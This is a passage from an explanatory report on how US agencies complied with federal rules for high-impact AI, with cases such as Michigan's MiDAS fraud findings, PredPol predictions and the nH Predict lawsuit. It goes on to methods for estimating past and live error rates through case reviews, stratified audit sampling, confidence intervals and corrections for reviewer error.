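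The logging duty on US agencies is weaker than the EU's. Vought asked for processes that allow traceability "where possible" and set no minimum period for keeping logs. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Some records that agencies do create with AI are "transitory", and staff may destroy them once nobody needs them. An agency with no logs may therefore have deleted them within the rules.

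A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. Agencies had 365 days to document that they had put the practices in place for all other high-impact uses. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

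Some systems are not subject to any duty. The memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered the Australian system that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. It also excludes AI in national security systems. The memorandum creates no rights for the public.

Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* notes that agencies could keep existing high-impact systems running during the year. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its classifier would have decided 480,000 claims in that time, with 4,800 mistakes at a 1% error rate or 24,000 at 5%. A year is far too long for one high-volume system. It is easier to defend for a department with dozens of systems to assess, but most agencies had earlier warning because the Biden administration introduced similar requirements in March 2024.

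### What agencies did by the deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and compared the answers with their public inventories of AI uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range of responses:

| Agency | Response around 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
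| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; paused or discontinued any that fell short, according to a spokesperson |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact |
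| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one remaining deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs had the most to do and gave the fullest response. But the 90 uses it listed did not include the chat tools that clinicians use to draft notes, because the department had not classed those tools as high-impact. An agency can complete every required form and still have no information about a system it left off its list.

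At the Justice Department, none of the FBI's nine high-impact AI uses had a completed impact assessment before the deadline, and continuous monitoring was still in progress, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department did, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it had classed as not high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because reclassification is easier. An agency that uses a waiver must still write a risk assessment and repeat a certification every year, while an agency that finds a use is not high-impact is freed from all seven duties. Reclassification can also make a system less visible, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to list ordinary commercial AI products individually unless they are high-impact, though agencies must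 certify that they use such products.

### Late updates and an inspection

Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. It had filled in most of the missing safeguards information for its high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found odd changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguards information it had supplied. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", although the department had said it became operational in September 2025. The tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress", disappeared.

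The update did bring some improvements. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond. The department raised the risk rating of one screening tool. It also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

All of these inventories rely on agencies' self-reporting. The Agriculture Department's inspector general checked one of them in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026. Of the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory, 73 had gone into operation without the security authorisation that department rules require, and two of the other nine lacked the required documents. The department compiled the inventory through an annual request to the owners of AI systems,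 so the inspectors could not verify that it was complete or accurate. They warned that relying mainly on self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and hide AI that staff use without approval.

A security authorisation shows that a senior official has accepted the risk of running a system. It doesn't show how often the system is wrong, so the figure of 73 is evidence of weak control rather than of bad decisions. Another finding matters more for monitoring. The inspectors asked for the department's assessments of eight uses that looked potentially high-impact, but the technology office had not performed or documented those assessments as required.

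This exposes a weakness in any rule that makes deployers comply or stop. The duty to stop applies only to high-impact uses, so a department that hasn't worked out which uses are high-impact can't tell which systems to stop. The inspectors concluded that the department had missed the April deadline, but they made four recommendations, none of which was to switch off a system. The department agreed to all four, including an impact assessment for every AI use, with target dates between June and December 2026.

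### The agencies' case for reclassifying

The agencies that reclassified their systems had support in the memorandum's text. Vought noted that AI can form part of a decision process in one of the listed areas without being "a principal basis" for the decision. Homeland Security relied on this for a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services listed only two high-impact uses among nearly 450. The department argued that a tool for processing notices about separated families only extracted key facts from the notices.

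The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave the fullest defence. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) argued that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, checks the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. Kupor applied this even to AI that screens résumés and recommends which applicants to reject.

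OPM's motive was practical. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. OPM also thought other agencies were avoiding useful tools because they read the high-impact standard too cautiously. Paying for impact assessments of a tool that drafts job adverts seems wasteful.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), he argued that a tool that assesses a candidate and makes a recommendation will strongly influence who gets the job, even if an official signs the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That question is easier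 to answer, but it would also cover many harmless search and transcription tools, leaving agencies less time for the dangerous ones.

Kupor's test is sound in principle, but a deployer with no monitoring can't show that its system passes. Kupor accepted that a use is high-impact if officials merely ratify what the AI produced, whatever the formal procedure. For résumé screening, the memorandum also requires agencies to establish accuracy by sampling. An agency that applied the test honestly would therefore have to do some of the measurement that reclassification seems to let it skip.

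Suppose the benefits office sends all 8,000 monthly refusals to officers and then declares that the classifier is no longer a principal basis for refusing claims. If officers open only one file in four, they approve the other 6,000 refusals without reading the files, and the declaration is false for those applicants. Without records of what the officers did, neither the office nor its overseer can tell whether the declaration is true.

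Staff cuts make the problem worse. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said that government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. Rojas was speaking about IT, not hiring or benefits, and a border agency official at the same event disagreed with him. But if other offices are also losing reviewers, a classification that depends on those reviewers' independent judgement will become less accurate each year.

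### Measurement, paperwork or reclassification?

The deadline stopped some systems. Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses from deployment, and Labor reported pausing or discontinuing any that did not meet the requirements. The deadline may also have ended the Hurricane Score, but Homeland Security gave no reason for retiring it.

The deadline's effect on reclassification is harder to measure. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, and GovExec (2026) counted 445 of them as high-impact. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one exemption for every four uses that kept the label. Some of those decisions date from the original inventories in January, and some are surely correct.

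The high-impact share also fell, from roughly 16% in 2024 (under slightly different definitions) to 12% in 2025. A good part of the fall comes from NASA rather than from widespread downgrading. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 by adding research projects, and it classed only one as high-impact. Without those 407 extra uses, the share would be about 14%.

The visible results of the deadline were mostly paperwork. The paperwork has some value, since an official who signs an impact assessment can be asked about it later, and an overseer can see from an empty field where to look. But FedScoop's reports on the deadline mention no agency that published an error rate. Vought didn't ask for one, so some agencies may have measured their systems without publishing the results.

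An overseer who wants measurements has to ask for them specifically. The benefits office could write "monitoring in place" on its form, or that officers re-decided 400 random claims in March and disagreed with the classifier on 14. Either entry would fill the box in an inventory, but only the second gives the overseer an error rate, about 3.5%.

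## What can still be learned about the period before measurement began?

If the benefits office checks 400 random claims from March, it learns how often the classifier was wrong in March. It learns little about the 720,000 claims it decided earlier, and it may still owe some of those claimants money. The office can often reconstruct much of what happened in that period from records it kept for other reasons, but it has to start before those records are lost.

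### Saving and linking the records

The first job is to list what survives:

| Trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in case files | What the system proposed or decided | Staff may have typed over them |
| Database timestamps | Which decisions a machine probably made | A fast officer can look like a machine |
| Vendor invoices | When use began and how it grew | They count requests or licences, not errors |
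| Vendor and server logs | Inputs, outputs and the version of the model | Vendors often delete them within months |
| Appeals and complaints | Kinds of error, and a minimum number | Most people never complain |
| Refunds and corrections | Errors the office has already accepted | They omit every error nobody found |

The office should then order a stop to all routine deletion, in writing, and tell the vendor to do the same. It should also ask the vendor to keep every past version of the model. If the old inputs survive, an analyst can run them through the old model to regenerate outputs that nobody saved. This works for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, but usually not for a chatbot.

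Next, the office has to link the records to the system. Claim numbers will connect most appeals and refunds to the original decisions. If a file doesn't show who decided the claim, the timestamp may help, since an officer would take longer than two seconds to refuse a claim. The office can test a timestamp rule on the last 90 days, where the vendor's logs show which claims the classifier handled. A rule that sorts 97% of those claims correctly is probably good enough for older ones, unless the office has changed its software since then. If nothing separates AI-written records from the rest, as with the clinical notes at Veterans Affairs, reviewers can only estimate an error rate for all the records together.

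### Deciding old cases again

The most reliable way to estimate a past error rate is a retrospective case review, in which competent people decide a random sample of old cases afresh:

1. List every case from the period, including closed and withdrawn ones.
2. Draw cases at random from each month, with separate samples of approvals and refusals.
3. Prepare a copy of each file without the system's output or the final decision, so that neither can sway the reviewers.
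4. Have two reviewers decide each case independently under the rules that applied at the time, and a third settle any disagreement.
5. Compare the results with the original decisions and note the reason for each difference.

At 8,000 refusals a month, the classifier has refused 144,000 claims in 18 months. Suppose reviewers re-decide 400 of them and would have granted 40. The estimated error rate among refusals would be 10%, or 14,400 people, and the true number would probably be between about 10,000 and 19,000. (The next section explains how to calculate such ranges.) Reviewing each of the 400 files twice, at 20 minutes a review, would take about 270 hours, or seven weeks of one officer's time. Reviewing all 144,000 refusals just once would take 48,000 hours, or about 28 years.

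A sample of 400 is too small to give a useful rate for each month, but the office can compare the first nine months with the last nine to look for a large change. It should also report how many of the sampled files it could not find. Those cases may well be worse than average, because an office that loses a file has often handled the claim badly in other ways.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. MiDAS made many of the fraud findings without an employee reviewing the case. Grant Bauserman, for example, received a demand for $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later declared its findings void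 and returned the money.

The agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015 and began to re-examine the old ones. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). After a member of Congress raised concerns about the remaining cases, the agency extended the review to findings in which staff had taken part, as it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover only findings that nobody had appealed:

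| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, by December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All findings by computer alone, by August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings that the computer began and an investigator then handled | 22,589 | 44% |

The well-known 93% figure therefore comes from an early batch. If that batch was part of the later 40,195, staff reversed only about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings. That rate is still terrible, but the difference shows why a deployer shouldn't judge a system by whichever cases it reviews first.

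The 85% figure is the share of fraud findings that were reversed on review, so it doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong across all claims or how much real fraud it missed. In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS was right that people had received money they were not entitled to but wrong that they had intended to commit fraud. That mistake was serious because a fraud finding brought penalties.

The agency also judged the old findings by newer rules and with newer evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for 6,872 reversals among the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages while claiming. The US Department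 of Labor later disallowed this practice. Another 15% of the reversals depended on new information from claimants, and 7.5% on evidence that arrived after the decision.

Reviewers at the benefits office should use everything now known to decide whether somebody deserves a refund. Judging the software's original decision that way is harsher, because the software could not have used information that came later. Reviewers should therefore record two answers for each case, one using the evidence and rules of the time and one using those of today.

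If the reasons for reversal show that one faulty calculation causes most of the errors, an analyst can search the database for every case that used it, which is far quicker than reading every file.

The 44% figure is evidence against relying on human involvement as a safeguard, since almost half the findings that investigators had handled still failed review. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many mistakes the investigators caught, because they may have received easier or harder cases than the computer handled alone. The agency was reviewing its own work and had an obvious interest in upholding it, which makes these high reversal rates more believable than low ones would have been.

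### Matching old predictions to crime reports

An analyst can check some systems' predictions against later events without asking anyone to re-decide a case. The news organisation The Markup did this for Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police had bought crime-prediction software from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a police shift of nearly 12 hours and a box about 500 feet square.

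The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how its journalists combined predictions they had found on an unsecured cloud server with crime reports and a log of officers' visits to the predicted locations, both supplied by the Plainfield police. The log mattered because a visit might have deterred the predicted crime, which would make a good prediction look wrong. Of the 38 police forces in The Markup's earlier investigation, only Plainfield provided enough of this data.

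The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,760 predictions the software made between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The journalists removed the 129 where an officer had visited the box, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type, in the right shift, inside a slightly enlarged box. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

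A rate that low was almost inevitable. The software made about 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even if the software had anticipated each of those crimes exactly once, only about 1.4% of its predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes it anticipated, 34 of 336 or 10%, is more informative. But neither figure shows whether the software did better than an experienced officer with a map. The Markup thought it was slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not calculate what chance alone would have produced.

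The analysis also counts a prediction as failed if the crime happened but nobody reported it, and The Markup cites a federal report that only 41% of victims of violent crime went to the police. The analysis can't show what harm the software did in Plainfield. The software may have done very little, since officials said they never used it to direct patrols, and the 129 visits support their account. For a buyer, that visit count may be the most useful result. The city paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to $15,500 for another, and a usage count would have revealed the waste much earlier.

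The journalists were lucky to have the predictions. They downloaded them from a server in January 2021, before access to it was restricted. By the time they published, Geolitica was preparing to close.

### Why appeals are not an error rate

Appeals are a poor substitute for a case review because the people who appealed differ from those who didn't, even though somebody has already reconsidered each appealed decision.

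A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, shows how misleading the resulting figures can be. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans within America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken and others, 2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to refuse care, that the tool has a "90% error rate", and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict for coverage decisions.

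Even if the plaintiffs' numbers are right, the 90% measures the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed, not the tool's error rate. The plaintiffs allege it "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't know it first-hand. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth replied that the figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance. Together, the two numbers are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the people who never appealed had received a wrong decision.

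The error rate is almost as uncertain for the whole Medicare Advantage market. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 307,000 denials, or 10% of the total. The error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

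People with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate the error rate among decisions that were not appealed. But very ill people may be unable to appeal even with a strong case, and others never receive or understand the decision letter. Some reversals also depend on evidence that the original decision-maker never had.

Michigan provides a rare comparison between people who appealed fraud findings and people who didn't. In 2015 its unemployment agency took back thousands of cases that were waiting for an appeal hearing. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reported that staff had reviewed 7,328 of them and upheld 8% as fraud. Staff later upheld 15% of the computer-only findings that nobody had appealed, so people who didn't appeal were almost as likely to have been wrongly accused as those who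 did. Across the full review, staff reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, all of which the agency would have missed if it had taken silence as agreement.

The benefits office should still read its appeals. The successful ones establish a minimum number of errors and show which kinds of claim to sample more heavily.

The court in the nH Predict case has allowed a different approach, comparing the insurer's conduct before and after it adopted the tool. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017, although the company said it had used nH Predict only since July 2019. The court cited a Senate report's finding that the insurer's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise doesn't prove that the extra denials were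 wrong, but the denial rate doesn't depend on who appealed.

Only the claims for breach of contract and bad faith remain, and the court has not decided whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

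### What staff remember

The office will also want a baseline from before the classifier was deployed. People who evaluate aid projects constantly face this problem, because funders often hire them when a project is nearly over and nobody measured conditions at the start. *Conducting Quality Impact Evaluations Under Budget, Time and Data Constraints* (Bamberger, 2006) describes how to rebuild a baseline from surveys others ran at the time, administrative records, people's memories, group discussions and interviews with well-informed individuals.

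Each source has problems. Administrative records may be incomplete, or slanted by staff who expected to be judged on the results, and they often lack reliable ID numbers for linking people across databases. A few confident speakers can dominate a group discussion. Bamberger therefore recommends triangulation, which means comparing estimates from two or more independent sources.

The benefits office's best source is its own old files. It can add claims from the year before launch to the case review, so the same reviewers judge the officers and the classifier by the same standard. It can then compare the officers' error rate with any quality checks from that year. If the rate is 6% in the review but 2% in the old checks, the office should find out why before using either number.

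Asking people what they remember is much cheaper. *Can we trust shoestring evaluations?*, a World Bank paper by the economist Martin Ravallion, tests how well this works. Researchers had surveyed households in poor areas of rural China before and after a large antipoverty programme. At the end they also asked people how their living standards had changed since the programme began, so Ravallion could compare their answers with the changes the surveys had measured.

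People's memories gave only a weak and biased indication of the measured changes in household consumption. Among households with the same measured change, those that had started out richer tended to remember more improvement. People in the programme's villages also gave too little weight to the first half of the period, when most of the benefits had arrived. Both the recalled and the measured data showed no significant long-term effect on average, but Ravallion warned that this was not because memory was a good substitute for measurement. One version of the memory-based method suggested a more positive effect than the full surveys did. He also stressed that this was a single study.

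Officers asked how accurate the classifier was last year have a harder task than the Chinese households, who at least experienced their own standard of living. The officers usually never learned which of the classifier's answers were right. They will probably remember dramatic failures and recent months best, and those who disliked the tool most may have left. Two members of the Plainfield police gave conflicting accounts of their software. On Geolitica's website, a sergeant praised it, citing a robbery that had happened ten feet from a prediction, and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the prediction boxes. A captain told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had really used the software much, if at all.

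Interviews work better for finding records than for estimating rates. An officer may not know whether the classifier was wrong 3% or 8% of the time, but may well remember things the analyst can check, such as an update after which it refused every student for a week, or a spreadsheet a colleague kept of its mistakes.

### Finding and paying the people harmed

Some information from this period cannot be recovered. If no log or old model survives, any answers that officers typed over are lost. No file will show who decided not to apply after hearing about a neighbour's refusal. A review can establish that the office wrongly refused a claim in May, but usually not whether the claimant lost their home because of it.

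Even a good case review identifies very few victims. In the example above, the office would learn that about 14,400 people were wrongly refused but could identify only 40 of them. To find the others, it has to search for whatever caused the errors or reopen every refusal, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. By August 2017, the state had begun refunding $20.8 million as a result of that review. Many people whose findings were reversed got nothing back, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the reversals it reported in May 2017.

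People who sued over MiDAS also faced a short deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the lawsuit could include only those from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, because the law allowed just six months to bring a claim. This excluded one of the three named plaintiffs. Another told the agency that he had not protested at first because its earlier messages had not reached him. A $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. Just over 3,000 people could share it, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. Some of the others had lost no money or had already got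 it back, but six months is far too short when people cannot know that software made the mistake.

The settlement was possible partly because the records were good. A mediator could use them to work out how many people the system had affected, how much the state had taken and how much it had already refunded, according to the State of Michigan (2022). Poor records can prevent a group from suing at all. In March 2026 the Minnesota federal court refused to let patients sue another UnitedHealth company as a class over HIV prevention coverage. The judge thought their expert's method of inferring from claims data who had received the relevant services was not rigorous enough, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). That case did not involve AI, but anyone suing over an AI system will have the same difficulty if nothing in the files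 shows which decisions it influenced. Delay matters too, as five of the eight plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are now the estates of patients who have died.

The benefits office can avoid much of this by acting before anyone sues. It should write to everyone whose claim the classifier rejected and offer a fresh decision, without asking them to prove that the classifier was wrong. If its records show that a rejection was wrong, it should pay without waiting for a reply. If its records are missing, it should accept a claimant's reasonable account, as the US Supreme Court did for workers whose employer had kept poor time records. Any deadline should run from the day the claimant learns of the problem. Some letters will go to old addresses, so the office should also try phone numbers, other agencies and local advice groups before it closes a case.

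## How can an error rate be measured on a live system?

The benefits office can find out how often its classifier is wrong now, even without past records. It needs an audit sample, a random set of live cases for people to check. A live audit works much like the review of old cases, but it is easier because the logs still exist and reviewers can phone the claimant to fill gaps in the file. Staff can also correct any mistake they find before it does much damage.

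### Setting up the audit

A computer draws cases at random from a complete list of the month's decisions, and reviewers decide each case themselves without seeing the system's output. Before they start, the office should write down what counts as an error.

The definition of an error can change the result more than anything else in the audit. Each year the US government estimates the share of improper spending in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A payment is proper only if the file contains enough documents to support it, according to a fact sheet from CMS (2026), the federal agency in charge. A payment can therefore be improper even if the patient was eligible and the amount was right. In 2025 about 6.1% of spending was improper, but KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program* reports that 77.2% of improper payments resulted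 from insufficient documentation. Leaving those out would cut the rate to about 1.4%. Some of the undocumented payments were probably wrong too, but how many can't be determined from the headline figure. The benefits office should record wrong decisions and missing evidence separately.

Generated text needs a more detailed definition of error, because a single piece of text can be wrong in several ways. A firm whose chatbot drafts letters to customers might count a letter as wrong if it contains any false statement that could change what the customer does, and count clumsy wording separately.

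Random selection allows 300 cases to represent 40,000. Staff must not replace a case because the file is long or the claimant is hard to reach, since the classifier may well be wrong more often on difficult cases. The list must also include cases where the system did nothing, such as patients a hospital alert never flagged.

To hide the classifier's answer, the office must also remove any letter or note that reveals it. When the output is text, the office can't hide it, because the reviewer has to judge it. The reviewer can instead list the main facts from the source documents before reading the draft, then compare the two.

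If officers already check every refusal as a temporary safeguard, the reviewers' answers should be compared with both the classifier's proposal and the final decision. The first comparison gives the classifier's error rate, and the second gives the error rate that claimants experience.

Second reviews show how reliable the reviewers are. Suppose a second officer independently decides 60 of the 300 claims and disagrees with the first officer on 6 of them. One of the two must be wrong each time, so their average error rate on those claims is at least 5%. With reviewers like that, an office would struggle to measure an error rate of 4% and should clarify its rules before going further. The 60 claims should be chosen at random, because if the office sends only the apparent errors to a second reviewer, it will remove false alarms but never find the errors that the first reviewer missed.

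At 20 minutes a review, the whole exercise takes 120 hours, or about three weeks of one officer's time.

### What 12 errors in 300 claims means

Suppose the reviewers find that the classifier was wrong on 12 of the 300 claims. The estimated error rate is then 4%, or 1,600 wrong decisions a month. Another sample of 300 claims would probably give a slightly different figure, so the office should also report a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such audits.

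The Wilson interval works well for low error rates. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two ends are:

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + *z*²/*n* ]

For the benefits office, this is (0.0464 ± 0.0231) ÷ 1.0128, or about 2.3% to 6.9%. The classifier therefore makes roughly 920 to 2,740 wrong decisions a month. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 1.8% to 6.2%. It fails when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a range from zero to zero.

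A system can still make errors even if an audit finds none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. More generally, if reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The benefits office's system could get all 300 sampled claims right and still make 400 wrong decisions a month.

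The width of the interval depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers check and hardly at all on how many the system handles. An office with 4 million claims a month would get almost the same interval from 300 checks. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases. To measure a 4% error rate to within one percentage point, the office would need about 1,500 claims and 500 hours of reviewing.

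The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't cover a poor definition of an error or reviewers who make mistakes.

### Why approvals and refusals need separate samples

An overall error rate of 4% doesn't show whether most of the errors are wrongful payments or wrongful refusals. A simple random sample is a poor way to find out, because only about 60 of the 300 claims will be refusals. If 6 of those are wrong, the estimated error rate among refusals is 10%, but the confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%, which means that between 370 and 1,610 people a month could be losing money they are owed.

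The office can fix this with stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups (strata) and sampling each separately. For the same amount of work, it could check 150 refusals and 150 approvals:

| | Decisions a month | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8,000 | 150 | 15 | 10% | 800 (490 to 1,270) |
| Approvals | 32,000 | 150 | 4 | 2.7% | 850 (330 to 2,130) |

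To get an overall rate, the office must weight each group by its share of all decisions: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.7% = 4.1%. Dividing the 19 errors by the 300 cases would give 6.3%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents refusals. The overall estimate is about as precise as before, while the range for wrongful refusals is much narrower.

U.S. states already measure errors in unemployment insurance by auditing a random sample of their decisions every week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets each state's minimum annual sample at 360 to 480 paid claims, depending on its workload, and 150 of each of three types of denial: those for too little past work, for the way the person left their last job, and for other reasons such as not looking for work. Investigators reread the file and gather new evidence from claimants, employers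 and others.

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that, over ten years, these audits found between 9% and 19% of denials to be improper. The figures cover all denials, whatever software the states used. They may be too low because denied claimants are harder to reach. In the 2024 audits, investigators did not interview the claimant in 19% of paid cases, compared with 41% to 56% of denials.

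The same data show how strata help to locate errors. In 2023 about 11% of denials for too little past work were improper. States had recalculated some of these claims before the audit without looking at an alternative period of earnings. The recalculated claims made up only 7% of the group, but 56% of them had been improperly denied, so they accounted for more than a third of the group's improper denials. An office that found a pattern like this could fix one procedure instead of retraining all its staff. Very small strata are useless for this purpose, however. Georgia's sample included only two cases from one category, so the 34% error rate it reported for that category is almost meaningless.

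Stratified sampling is also the best way to find rare, serious errors. Suppose 40 of the benefits office's 40,000 monthly decisions leave a family with no income at all. A random sample of 300 decisions has only a 26% chance of including any of them. If an analyst can identify 2,000 high-risk claims that contain 30 of the 40, a random sample of 200 of those claims has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The analyst might look for claimants with children and no other income, or cases where the classifier's confidence was low. The office should still sample the other 38,000 claims, because the analyst may be wrong about which cases are risky.

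### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors and object to some correct decisions. Two numbers describe how well they do. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that they identify as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct decisions that they accept. If the office knows both, it can use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

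Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flag 10% of decisions as wrong. The corrected error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 59 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 53 of them. They also flag 47 of the 941 correct decisions, so almost half of the 100 decisions they flag are actually correct.

The same reviewers could have produced the 4% in the 300-claim audit only by chance, because with a specificity of 0.95 they would wrongly reject about 5% of correct decisions even if the classifier made no mistakes. The formula would therefore give a negative error rate. With a specificity of 0.99, the corrected rate would be 3.4%. When errors are rare, small differences in specificity affect the corrected rate much more than differences in sensitivity do.

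Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible result, such as a negative rate, shows that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces the negative rate with zero whenever an AI classifier with a specificity of 0.968 flags fewer than 3.2% of cases. An office that did this would report no errors when its reviewers were too inaccurate to measure a rate that low.

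The correction also adds uncertainty, because it relies on an estimate of the reviewers' accuracy from a limited number of cases. Edwards and colleagues applied it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction cut the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which researchers had estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

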